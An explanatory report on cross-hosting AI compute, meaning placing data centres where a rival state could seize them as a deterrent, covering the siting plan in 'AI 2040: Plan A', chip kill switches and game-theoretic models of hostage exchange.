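# Hosting AI compute on rival territory as a deterrent against seizure

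## Why the location of AI compute creates a seizure problem

AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, together with the data centres that house and power them. Training produces a model, and inference runs it to answer users. Both need large amounts of the same kind of hardware, all of which is on some state's territory, so that state's police can enter the data centres. This access matters little while AI is an ordinary business among friendly countries. It matters more once governments treat compute as a strategic asset, and more still if they sign agreements to disclose to each other where all of it is.

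### What a large cluster looks like

Analysts usually measure AI compute in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* prices at $40,000. Newer systems pack 72 chips into one rack, a cabinet that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes as a little over two metres tall, on about half a square metre of floor. Such a rack draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat.

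The biggest sites hold thousands of these racks or their equivalent. The largest by computing capacity in Epoch AI's public database, *Data Centers*, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The 96 sites in the database could together draw 19.6 gigawatts, including cooling. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

Suppose a company from state A owns a 100-megawatt data centre in state B. A site of that size is large, but no longer large enough to train the leading models. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical data centre of this size. The American version is worth roughly $10 billion over a twelve-year life and earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A typical American project takes about two years to go from approval to running chips. According to TechRadar's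 *This is what Nvidia’s exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, a 72-chip rack weighs 1.36 tonnes and draws 120 kilowatts. If all 100 megawatts went to these racks, the site would hold about 830 of them, with some 60,000 chips and a combined weight of over 1,100 tonnes.

The company could not keep the site secret, because cooling equipment has to sit outdoors, where satellites photograph it. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of cooling equipment to study a site in Inner Mongolia that Huawei fills with its own chips. It estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. It dates the opening of one building partly from the blur of moving fans on the cooling towers and the cars parked out front. The estimate also relies on a reported figure for how full the racks in the district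 are. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group's database covered only about 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Intelligence services presumably see more, but overhead images seldom settle who is using the chips inside a building.

The company also could not evacuate the site quickly. A rack is useless without liquid cooling and a very large power supply, and few spare buildings have both. Individual chips are easier to move. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while other designs, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, are much harder to steal. With some warning, A's company might get some of its chips out, but it would have nowhere to run them. A replacement site usually takes about two years to build, though xAI reportedly built its first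 Colossus cluster in 122 days. Spreading the chips over many small rooms would not restore the lost capacity, at least for training. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

### Why some proposals gather the chips together

Companies already build large AI data centres for commercial reasons. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would go further and move nearly all AI chips into declared facilities, which are data centres that each party to an agreement reports to the others and opens to agreed monitoring.

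Concentrating AI chips in a few monitored facilities makes an agreement easier to verify. If a government promises not to train a dangerous system, a rival can check that promise only if it can find the government's chips and inspectors can watch them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000, outside monitored facilities. Consolidation leaves inspectors fewer places to visit and lets them stay on site. It also makes violations easier to prove, since any large cluster elsewhere breaks the agreement regardless of its stated purpose.

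AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a similar scheme. The group of AI forecasters published this scenario in July 2026 under the name Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to licensed "whitesites" that the other side's auditors may inspect. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, though no government has attempted such a search.

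Concentrating chips in declared facilities makes them easier to count but also easier to seize. If the imagined site's 60,000 chips were instead spread across sixty rooms in ten countries, a government that wanted them would have to find each room and persuade or coerce nine other governments, and its first raid would warn the owner about the rest. When the chips are all in one declared building in state B, the government there can seize them with one order to a police commander, who already has the address, the floor plan and an inventory that inspectors have checked. An agreement that puts 98.5% of a country's chips in declared facilities therefore leaves that share within reach of whoever controls the territory.

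Moving the compute changes which state can take control of it, but doesn't remove that power. If state A keeps its declared facilities at home, foreign police can't enter them, but A can expel the auditors and keep using every chip. Its rivals can then do little short of attacking the buildings. If A's facilities are in state B, A can't break out of the agreement as easily, but B can seize them.

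A milder form of the problem already exists without any treaty. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites, the host states may gain leverage in diplomatic disputes, and that the United States could not easily escape that leverage because relocation would cost too much. Brookings is concerned more with pressure than with confiscation, but a host's pressure is effective partly because everyone knows it could seize the data centres next.

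### Owner, operator, host and supplier

Several parties own or control parts of a data centre, and they are often different companies in different countries. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which is named after both Amazon and Anthropic, and Oracle owns the chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. An AI developer may own nothing in a data centre except its models.

The company that owns the hardware can decide what to install and when to replace it, it can sue, and it can stop investing. None of this helps much if soldiers come to seize the hardware. The owner state, here A, can give the company orders and can retaliate against B in ways that no company can.

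The operator has people in the building and the administrator passwords, so in the first hour of a crisis it can probably do more than anyone else. It can halt the jobs, wipe the storage, or hand over the keys. Much depends on who owns the operator. If it is a local company whose engineers are citizens of B with families there, B can compel them to cooperate, and A's company may first learn of the seizure when its logins stop working.

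The host state, B, controls the police, the courts, the permits, the power grid and the cables. It can also obtain a lot without seizing anything. Many governments can legally force companies to disclose data or change their operations, as Brookings points out, and even close allies use these powers differently.

The chip supplier has nobody on site and may have no contract with B at all. Its leverage takes longer to work. Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. A supplier, or the government that regulates it, can refuse B spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. It could do more if the chips transmitted their location. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended location verification for AI chips, though TrendForce's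 *Trump’s AI Action Plan Launches, But Key Details Like Chip Location Verification* (2025) noted that the details remained unclear. To disable a chip as well as locate it, the supplier would need a chip lock, a technical measure that stops a chip from working unless it keeps receiving authorisation. Whoever issues the authorisation would then hold the real power.

### Four ways to lose a data centre

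Seizure means taking physical or legal control of a facility against its owner's will. It can happen quietly, as when a court in B appoints an administrator over the 100-megawatt site and the staff come to work the next day under a new manager. A's company loses the use of 60,000 chips, and B may gain it. B can also bargain by offering to return the site.

Destroying a site does not require control of the ground, and it leaves nobody able to use the site. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East. Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. An attacker can take a whole cluster offline without hitting the chips, by knocking out transformers, generators or cooling. Any state with drones in range could do this to the site in B, including states that have no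 quarrel with B.

Remote shutdown stops the chips without damaging the building. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a system for Plan A in which American chips would need a steady supply of encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. Either country could stop the other's chips from thousands of kilometres away by withholding the messages, and restart them by resuming the messages. The method fails if someone has tampered with the mechanism beforehand, and Forethought notes that a state planning to break the agreement might secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its own chips.

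Of the four, denying power or network access is the easiest for a host. B can disconnect the site from its grid or cut its data cables without entering the building. Backup generators, typically diesel, would power the site for a time. Some data centres run their own natural gas turbines, but B can cut off the gas too if it arrives through B's pipeline. Cutting the cables is less effective because the chips could finish a training run with no outside connection, though the result could then leave the building only by road. B can also call a disconnection a technical fault and reverse it within the hour, so disconnection works better as a warning than as a way to do lasting harm.

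One of these can turn into another within hours. If B's police arrive to seize the site, the operator's engineers may destroy what they can before leaving, and B ends up with a partly ruined building that it had meant to use. But seizure is the only one of the four that can give B the hardware as well as hurt A.

### What the captor would get

A state that seized the facility would not obtain the whole $10 billion. A facility's captor value is the fraction of its value to its owner that a captor could obtain, and it depends on which of the contents the captor can use.

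Chips account for most of the monetary value a captor could seize, because computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's cost. They lose value quickly, and without the supplier's help a captor would be running an ageing cluster with no spares. A state that can buy all the chips it wants would only save money by seizing them, but they could be worth more than their price to a state that export controls shut out of the market.

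B could more dependably use the power and cooling equipment after a seizure. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Bernstein, an investment research firm, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of total spending, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers. B could connect the equipment to its own grid or its own chips, and no foreign supplier needs to approve the use of an ordinary transformer.

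B can copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A's developer presumably keeps copies elsewhere and loses nothing it needs, while B may gain a system that was very expensive to train. B would keep its copy even if it returned the building. However, the operator can erase weights faster than anything else at the site, weights lose value as better models appear, and a spy or hacker may be able to steal them without a seizure. B could also copy training data and customer records. These may be more useful to B for intelligence gathering than for AI, and B might have obtained some of them through its own courts anyway.

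B's last gain from seizure is the harm to A. Two years without the site would cost A's company nearly $5 billion in revenue at the opening rate of $200 million a month, plus the cost of new hardware. If A and B are racing to build more capable AI, B may care more about stopping A from using the chips than about using them itself. No precaution A takes inside the building can prevent this loss. Encryption protects the weights, and a chip lock could leave B with 1,100 tonnes of unusable racks, but A would still lose the use of 60,000 chips.

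Technical precautions can therefore reduce what a state gains from seizure but not eliminate it, so the remaining option is to make sure the seizing state would lose something too. In cross-hosting, two or more states each keep part of their AI compute where a rival can seize or disable it. The chips and buildings then serve as what deterrence theorists call hostages, things of value that one party leaves within another's reach to make a promise believable. If B takes A's data centre, A can take B's, and the hope is that neither will want to go first.

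## What cross-hosting is and how its versions differ

Few people have written specifically about cross-hosting, and those who propose something like it use other names, so this report uses a working definition. An arrangement counts as cross-hosting if each side keeps compute outside its own territory that the other could quickly seize or disable, and both sides know this.

### Three conditions

Suppose the company from state A keeps its 100-megawatt data centre in state B, and a company from B now opens a similar one in A. Both states then have exposure, which is the amount of a state's compute that a rival could seize or disable. The sites need not match exactly, but B would have little to lose if it had only a few racks in A.

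How quickly a government must be able to seize the other side's site depends on what the other side could do in the meantime. Suppose B seizes A's site, and A's government has to win a court case before it can seize B's. If B's engineers could unplug and load twenty racks a day, they would empty an 830-rack site in about six weeks. A would probably still be waiting for its first hearing, and might win its case only after the hardware was gone.

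The third condition is knowledge, because a threat can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. If A's intelligence service secretly built an off switch into the chips that B uses at home, the switch would not deter B, and if A announced it, B's engineers would start looking for it. A data center's location works better as a deterrent because everyone can see which country it is in, and modifying the hardware can't change that.

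Ordinary hosting abroad usually fails the first condition. If an American company builds a data centre in a Gulf state that has no comparable compute on American soil, the host can seize the data centre and leave the United States with nothing similar to seize in return. The United States could respond in other ways, such as sanctions or a halt to chip exports, and these might well be enough. But they are slower, and the host would keep the chips it had taken.

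Commercial incentives tend to produce this one-way hosting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build, largely because major projects move fastest there. It estimates that a year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. A company facing a loss that large builds where it can finish soonest. It has no reason to ask whether the host has placed anything of equal value within reach of the company's own government, so states that want mutual exposure will have to arrange it.

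In cross-hosting, the owner state deliberately places compute where its rival could take it without attacking the owner's homeland. This gives the rival a threat that it might be willing to carry out in a crisis short of war. Two states whose missiles can disable each other's data centres anywhere are in a different situation, even though each can threaten the other's compute. Their situation is closer to the one described by Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, whether by quietly spoiling a training run, bombing a data centre or something in between.

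### Where the compute could stand

No government has tried cross-hosting AI compute as a deterrent, so any comparison of its versions must rely on reasoning about who would control what. The main choice is where to put the data centers. In the table, C is a third country close to B, and D is a third country close to A.

| Version | Who can seize | Who can destroy | Which governments must consent |
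|---|---|---|---|
| On the rival's own soil: A's compute in B, B's in A | The host state, with its ordinary police | The host state, or the owner's staff if they get enough warning | A and B |
| In a third country within the rival's reach: A's compute in C, B's in D | The host state, or the rival if it sends troops or wins the host over | The owner's staff, the host state, or the rival's forces | A, B, C and D |
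| Spread over several hosts | Each host, but only its own share; the rival, wherever its forces can reach | The owner's staff at each site, each host, or the rival's forces where they can reach | A, B and every host |

In the simplest version, each side puts compute on the other's soil. Retaliation is most reliable in this version. If B seizes A's data centre, A can still send police to seize B's, because A's response doesn't depend on anything B has taken. Neither state needs outside help or an army that can fight abroad.

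One drawback of this version is that the host can seize the chips without warning. Police based ten minutes away could be inside before the staff had destroyed much, giving the host a good chance of getting the chips intact. Between the United States and China, this version would also require American companies to ship their best chips to China, which is roughly what American export controls exist to prevent. Each host could also use the site's power and cables as leverage in even minor disputes.

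If A's data centre is in a third country, C, B's troops have to cross a border to reach it. That may give A's staff hours of warning, perhaps days, and they can use the time to destroy the chips. B can still threaten A with the loss of the site but can expect to gain much less from taking it. But if C is too close to B, or too friendly with it, the staff get no warning, and if C is on the other side of the world, B can't act quickly and the second condition fails. Few countries are likely to fit, and those that do will tend to be small neighbours of great powers.

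In this version, C can also seize A's data centre. Its own police can do so without help from B, and C may have no compute in A to lose. The arrangement between A and C is therefore one-way hosting, with all its weaknesses. A has to hope that C values the rent and the jobs, or fears A's displeasure, more than it values the chips. C could also change sides after an election, or sell its cooperation to B.

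Spreading the compute over several hosts limits what any one of them can take. If A divided its 60,000 chips evenly among ten countries, a host that seized its share would get only 6,000. The split would reduce performance, however, because a developer can't easily train one large model on chips scattered across ten countries.

Less obviously, dispersal can also weaken deterrence. Cross-hosting depends on each rival being able to hurt the other, and a rival that must persuade ten governments before it can act poses little threat. Suppose A spreads its compute among neutral countries while B keeps all of its own in one place near A. A can now seize B's compute in a day, while B can do very little to A. Dispersal has protected A from its hosts but removed B's means of deterring A, which defeats the purpose if the arrangement is meant to restrain both sides. A could avoid this by choosing ten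 hosts within B's reach, if it could find that many.

The two aims can conflict within a single plan. According to Astral Codex Ten, countries other than the United States and China would agree to follow Plan A's rules in return for shared benefits, including data centres on their territory. That would spread compute widely, but the plan's deterrent, as its commentators describe it, requires new data centres in places that a particular rival can overrun.

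### The siting plan in "AI 2040: Plan A"

Plan A comes closest to a worked-out cross-hosting scheme. Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project and one of the scenario's six authors, explained its reasoning in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would slow AI research but keep building data centres. If the agreement collapsed some years later, both would start racing again with far more chips than before. In Kokotajlo's example, countries that were a year away from superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 because of the added chips. He therefore wants the data centres that the two countries build after the deal to disappear if it collapses.

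The authors call the arrangement meant to achieve this "mutually assured compute destruction" (MACD). The term is modeled on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without causing its own destruction. Under MACD, each power can destroy the other's compute but would lose its own by doing so.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes the siting rule as it stood in the scenario's text in early October 2026. China and the United States agree to build their new data centres in the third countries least secure against the rival's military, so China's go to Canada and America's go to Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, names the same hosts and complains that the plan treats sovereign countries as convenient geography. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if Canadians didn't want Chinese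 data centres, the parties could pick a country that did.

The deal could break down if one country started an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and ignored every protest. It could also break down if one country stopped letting others see what its data centres were doing, or if the two went to war over something unrelated, such as Taiwan. In Hamamoto's account, the United States and Canada would then move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy the chips there rather than let the Americans have them. Kokotajlo expects the people inside the data centres to destroy the chips. China would move against the American data centres in Mongolia, with the same result. Both countries would lose the new chips and return to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

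A seizure by the host state triggers the destruction, but the owner's staff carry it out. The plan therefore depends heavily on a few frightened people having the tools, orders and time to destroy the chips. If they hesitate, perhaps because their government hopes to negotiate the site's return, the host state gets working chips. It would then enter the renewed race with more compute than before, which is nearly the opposite of what the plan intends. The choice of guards would also matter a lot, because guards from the owner state could hold the gate while the staff destroyed the chips, whereas guards from the host state might arrest them.

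MACD applies only to compute built after the deal, so on the day of signing there would be nothing to destroy. If all later growth went into exposed sites, they would hold more than 99% of the world's AI compute within about five years. Hamamoto reports that 0.001% of world compute in the scenario's 2029 accounting is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion. The threat would therefore be weakest when the agreement was new, and later so large that carrying it out would wreck both economies. Kokotajlo accepts that the loss would start out significant and grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

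Kokotajlo recommends both siting and the remote shutdown that Forethought describes, in which each country's chips depend on messages from the other. He calls the shutdown a kill switch and concedes that governments might suspect a hack or a back door. He presents the Mongolian and Canadian sites as a blunt alternative that is harder to defeat by deception. He thinks either method might be enough alone, but he would use both.

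Kokotajlo argues for moving the buildings abroad mainly because it lowers the risk of escalation. If American data centres stood in Northern Virginia, China could destroy them only by firing missiles at the outskirts of Washington, which could easily start a world war. Losing a site in Mongolia would be an economic disaster but would kill few people, if any. He also wants any move against a site to be very expensive for the government that makes it, so that governments don't threaten each other's compute over a tariff.

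The plan depends on AI progress coming mainly from hardware. According to Hamamoto, the states running the agreement steer research towards bigger training runs and away from algorithmic breakthroughs, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would also be very happy with a variant that bans new data centres and allows more algorithmic progress. That variant would leave hardly any new compute to host, so MACD would serve no purpose.

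When A and B host each other's data centres as a defence against seizure, the arrangement is meant to guarantee only that neither side will seize the other's. In Plan A, the data centres mainly back a pledge not to race towards superintelligence, and seizure is the penalty for breaking it. That pledge largely includes the first, since if the United States seized China's sites in Canada over a trade dispute, it would have to expect to lose its own in Mongolia. But the same chips can't easily guarantee both promises at once. If China has already lost its data centres in Canada over some other quarrel, the United States can no longer use the threat of seizing them to stop a Chinese intelligence explosion.

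On paper, the siting plan meets all three conditions. Both rivals are exposed, the hosts border them, and the agreement makes the arrangement public. But the speeds at which the rivals could seize the sites are less equal than the shared borders suggest. Canada is an American ally and takes part in the seizure in Hamamoto's account, so local police with a court order could be the first to enter the Chinese sites there. Mongolia is not a Chinese ally. To take the American sites there, China would have to win over the government or invade a sovereign state that also borders Russia, and it might hesitate for reasons unrelated to compute. The Chinese sites are therefore probably easier to take than the American ones, and Chinese negotiators would presumably notice this disadvantage.

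The authors don't expect any of this to happen soon or smoothly. Friedman reports that they individually put the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%, and that their analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the second figure is roughly right, the two governments would have to plan for a breakdown as a likely event. The plan leaves most matters between ordinary quarrels and the destruction of everything to bargaining. When a critic objected to this, the AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose, and that letting governments handle disputes case by case would still improve on the present.

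### Joint projects and control built into chips

States could also deal with seizure by owning their compute jointly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a modest version of a joint site. Each country would keep its own data centres and install special-purpose verification hardware in them. The parties would also set up one mutually verified data centre, which could run calculations on confidential records without revealing them to the other side. The initiative thinks a scheme like this could work within a few years with serious effort.

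A host that seized this kind of checking site would gain few chips. It would mostly destroy the means by which it and its rivals reassure each other, which is some deterrent. But the big national data centres would stay where they are, so the scheme would not change the wider seizure problem.

An international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would go much further, with member states pooling their chips, money and researchers to train models together. Inspection would become easier because every member would have its own people inside, but seizure would become more tempting because the building would hold every member's chips and possibly the best model in the world. A host that seized the building would anger its partners, but its own share of the project would be safe from them on its own soil.

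A member that seized the project would lose its partners' goodwill and future contributions, but they could not physically take anything in return. The members could put the project in a neutral country, but that country could then seize it. They could instead divide the project among themselves so that no part was much use alone, but this would bring back a form of cross-hosting and the difficulty of training across distant sites. Wherever the project was located, its voting rules would determine who was formally in charge, but the engineers would run it day to day, and the host would have the most power in a crisis.

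The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM, combining joint control with threats. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would at first use a streamlined decision-making process modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community. Six western European states founded that community in the early 1950s and put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, but the mines stayed where they were, and French police could still have entered a French one. Similarly, the compute organisation could decide who may use the chips and for what, and a government that seized them would be openly defying the other members, who might respond with sabotage. But joint decision-making doesn't by itself put any member's chips within another's physical reach.

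With control built into the chips, by contrast, the chips stay at home and the hardware itself limits how they can be used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides comprehensive international agreements of this type into those based on verification and those based on rulesets. Roughly, chips under the first kind would produce evidence of how they had been used, and chips under the second would block uses that the rules forbid. The paper also considers adding discretionary enforcement, in which someone could decide at the time whether to intervene.

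None of these stops police from entering a building, though the seized chips might still obey the old rules. Whoever could write or update the rules would hold the power. If that were an international body, governments would fight over its votes. If it were the chip designer, other governments would worry about the designer's home government, which for most of today's leading chips is the US government. Plan A's kill switches avoid a central controller by giving each country's switch to its rival.

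The switches would let the United States keep its data centres at home, safe from foreign police. China could also restart the chips after a dispute, which it couldn't do with chips that American staff had smashed in Mongolia. The weakness is that the tampering Forethought warns of would let the United States break the agreement and keep computing.

This is a good argument for using both methods, as Kokotajlo prefers, because the data centre would still be in Mongolia if an American engineer disabled the switch. But with both in place, each country would have to worry about a software fault on the other side as well as an army next to its data centres, and it could lose its chips to either even if nobody had broken the agreement.

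## When exposed property deters seizure

The reasoning behind a threat to a rival's compute is the same whether a state uses an army next to a data centre or a switch inside a chip. Economists and game theorists worked out most of it long before AI data centres existed. Some of it applies easily to chips, but chips differ from the classic hostages in important ways.

### Hostages in place of trust

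In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) asked how enemies can keep an agreement when they don't trust each other and no court will enforce it. He suggested learning from gangsters and ancient despots, who exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show that it was safe, and met in places too public for a massacre. He thought the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union was a vast exchange of hostages. Each side's people were hostages even at home, because nuclear weapons could reach them there, whereas a king once had to send his daughter to his enemy's court.

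Cross-hosting returns to the older, physical kind of exchange, so that retaliation doesn't require missiles.

Schelling imagined an extreme version of the physical exchange, in which every American five-year-old attended kindergarten in Russia, in schools that Americans had built there for the purpose, and each new class arrived before the old one left. He saw no chance that the United States would then launch a surprise nuclear attack, but he doubted that Americans could be sure that the Russians were sure of this. He thought the main drawback of hostages was that neither side can see what the other really values, such as whether a king likes the daughter he has sent.

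Chips are easier to value than daughters because they have a market price, but B can't look up what a data centre is worth to A's government. That value depends partly on what else A has. If A has a covert reserve, meaning compute it hides from the other parties, losing its site in B would hurt it less than B believes. Overlap matters for chips as it does for kindergarten classes, because owners replace their hardware every few years. A state that was slow to install new chips abroad could let its exposure shrink without announcing a withdrawal.

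Schelling showed that some threats work only when paired with a promise. If country B threatens to take country A's data centre in response to A taking B's, it must also convince A that it will otherwise leave A's data centre alone. If A expects to lose its site whatever it does, it may as well seize B's first. A government that talks constantly about seizing foreign compute therefore weakens its own deterrent.

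Friedman objects to Plan A, arguing that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. Schelling would have agreed, because he considered the balance of terror stable only if neither side could use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore wanted both sides to protect their missiles better than their cities, and he thought missile submarines that nobody could find might reassure both sides.

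The simplest version of cross-hosting passes this test, since losing a site abroad doesn't weaken B's police at home. But unlike children, chips can also be instruments of power. If B's military came to depend on AI systems running in its site in A, then A could weaken B's ability to respond by seizing the site. B would be like an air force that parks its bombers in the open, and in a crisis it would feel pressure to act first. A state would therefore be wise to expose only compute that it values but does not need for retaliation, which limits how much it can safely expose.

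### What makes a good hostage

Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business. He distinguished credible threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage over a rival, from credible commitments, which parties make to each other to protect a relationship. Cross-hosting has features of both, because the parties make reciprocal commitments but remain rivals.

Williamson's best-known illustration is about a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one of them away as a hostage. He should send the uglier one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is therefore something its giver values highly but its holder has little use for. Ordinary collateral is different, since a bank that repossesses a house can sell it for roughly what the owner could. In cross-hosting, the captor value h measures how far a data centre falls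 short of Williamson's ideal. If h is 0, the captor gets nothing it can use. If h is close to 1, the captor gains nearly as much as the owner loses, as it would by seizing cash.

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the sociologist Werner Raub uses a model called the Trust Game to work out how valuable a hostage must be to deter cheating. One player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour that trust or abuse it. If abuse is more profitable, a rational first player refuses, and both miss out on a deal they would have preferred to no deal. Raub then lets the second player first post a hostage, which that player loses by abusing trust. In the simplest version, the deal can go ahead if the hostage is worth more to its giver than the extra profit from cheating.

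Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty limiting AI training is worth 50 to A if A keeps it and 80 if A secretly breaks it, while having no treaty is worth 20. A would gain 30 by cheating, so B won't sign. If A exposes compute that it values at more than 30, it would lose more by cheating than it would gain, and B can sign. The exposure needed depends on the temptation to cheat, so a hundred-megawatt site might easily secure a promise about customer data but fall far short of securing a promise not to race for superintelligence.

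A hostage can also be too valuable. In a fuller version of Raub's model, the giver may lose the hostage through bad luck, without having cheated. In the treaty example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a false alarm costs A its site despite its compliance. A gains 30 from having the treaty, so it will refuse to expose more than 300. It must also expose a little over 33, because cheating now raises its chance of losing the site by only 90 percentage points, from 10% to 100%. If the chance of a false alarm rises to 50%, the upper and lower limits meet at 60, and no hostage makes the treaty work.

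This is a problem for Plan A, which would expose nearly all of both countries' compute under an agreement it estimates has a roughly even chance of failing. If compliant countries often lost their data centres in such failures, a sensible government might refuse to expose so much.

Raub also shows that posting a hostage can reveal intentions. His example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. An employee who expects an offer from another city would lose more by buying, so the purchase suggests that the buyer plans to stay. Similarly, a government that planned to break an agreement next year would be reluctant to tie up its best chips abroad. But the signal is informative only if a dishonest government would lose more by giving it than an honest one would. Sending chips that were due for replacement anyway would reveal little about a government's intentions.

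### What experiments have found

Raub and Keren's *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993) presents a game-theoretic model of hostage posting and tests its predictions in several laboratory experiments. The results supported a role for both subgame perfect equilibrium and maximin reasoning. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that every player would still want to follow at each later stage of the game, so nobody relies on an empty threat. A maximin strategy is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (1993), by the same researchers, also reports experiments designed to test how well the theory describes what people do.

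According to Raub, these experiments and later ones by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens suggest that people trust and cooperate much more when the injured party receives something of value from the forfeited hostage. Williamson's king might not expect this, but such a hostage works partly as insurance, because it gives the cheated party some compensation.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In Raub's basic model, the rules of the game ensure that the giver loses the hostage only by abusing trust. No such rule binds a host state, whose police can seize a data centre at any time. Property that would compensate an honest host after a betrayal would also tempt a dishonest host to steal it. Raub calls this danger the "expropriation hazard", a term he takes from Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), and he points to hostages on both sides as the obvious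 remedy when both parties can cheat.

The experiments are decent evidence that people understand hostages and respond to them sensibly, but weaker evidence about governments, which decide by committee, face far larger stakes and have no experimenter to stop them from stealing.

### The arithmetic of one exchange

Suppose that state A has compute worth S_A within state B's reach, and B has compute worth S_B within A's reach. Each state values its own site at its full worth and can obtain a fraction h of the worth of any site it seizes. The calculations below are illustrative and use invented numbers, since no published work appears to do them for AI compute.

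If A seizes B's compute and B seizes A's in return, A gains h·S_B and loses S_A, for a net change of h·S_B − S_A. B's net change is h·S_A − S_B.

| A's exposure | B's exposure | h | A's change | B's change | A's gain relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.9 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | −80 | −80 | 0 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.9 | +35 | −60 | +95 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.2 | −70 | −130 | +60 |

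When both governments have equal exposure and the chips are reusable, mutual seizure is nearly a swap. Each government loses its own building and gets the other's, for a net loss of 10 units, which an angry government might accept. If captors can use only a fifth of what they take, the net loss is 80 units. Chip locks and other ways of lowering h, the share of seized property a captor can use, therefore matter a great deal to the scheme.

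Unequal exposure is worse. If A has 100 units at risk and B has 150, A profits from seizure when h is above two-thirds (100 divided by 150), even if B retaliates in full. At h = 0.2, A would instead lose 70 units.

These figures assume that B is certain to retaliate. If the chance of retaliation is p, A's expected net gain from seizing is h·S_B − p·S_A. With equal exposure, seizing pays whenever p is less than h. To be deterred, A must believe that B is at least 90% likely to retaliate if h is 0.9, or at least 20% likely if h is 0.2. A low captor value increases each side's net loss from mutual seizure and allows deterrence to work even when one side has considerable doubt that the other would retaliate.

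### States that care about the gap

The calculation changes if A cares only about its position relative to B. Subtracting B's change from A's gives

(h·S_B − S_A) − (h·S_A − S_B) = (1 + h)(S_B − S_A).

When the exposures are equal, the result is zero for every value of h. Both sides may lose 10 units or 80, but the gap between them doesn't change, so the prospect of mutual seizure doesn't deter a state that cares only about the gap. If B might not retaliate, such a state can expect to gain by seizing. With h at 0.2 and a 90% chance of retaliation, A's expected relative gain is 12 units.

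When B has more property exposed than A, lowering h doesn't remove A's incentive to seize. In the example where A has 100 units exposed and B has 150, A would gain 50 units relative to B even if the captured chips were useless. That incentive disappears only if A has at least as much exposed as B.

Most governments probably care about both their own losses and their rival's. Suppose A counts every unit that B loses as half a unit gained. With equal exposure, mutual seizure then feels to A like a loss of 40 instead of 80 at h = 0.2, and 5 instead of 10 at h = 0.9. More generally, if A gives B's losses a weight of r, A's effective loss from mutual seizure is (1 − r)(1 − h)S, where S is each side's exposure.

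How much a government cares about the gap between its losses and its rival's will depend on the quarrel. In a dispute about tariffs, it would mostly want its own data centre back. If it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the others, it might accept enormous losses that its rival shared. But if A and B each lost 80 units while a third power lost nothing, both would fall behind that third power, which would also matter to a government concerned about its rank.

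Plan A depends less on fear of loss than a pure defence against seizure would, because destroying the new data centres would slow the race even if the threat of destroying them had failed to deter racing.
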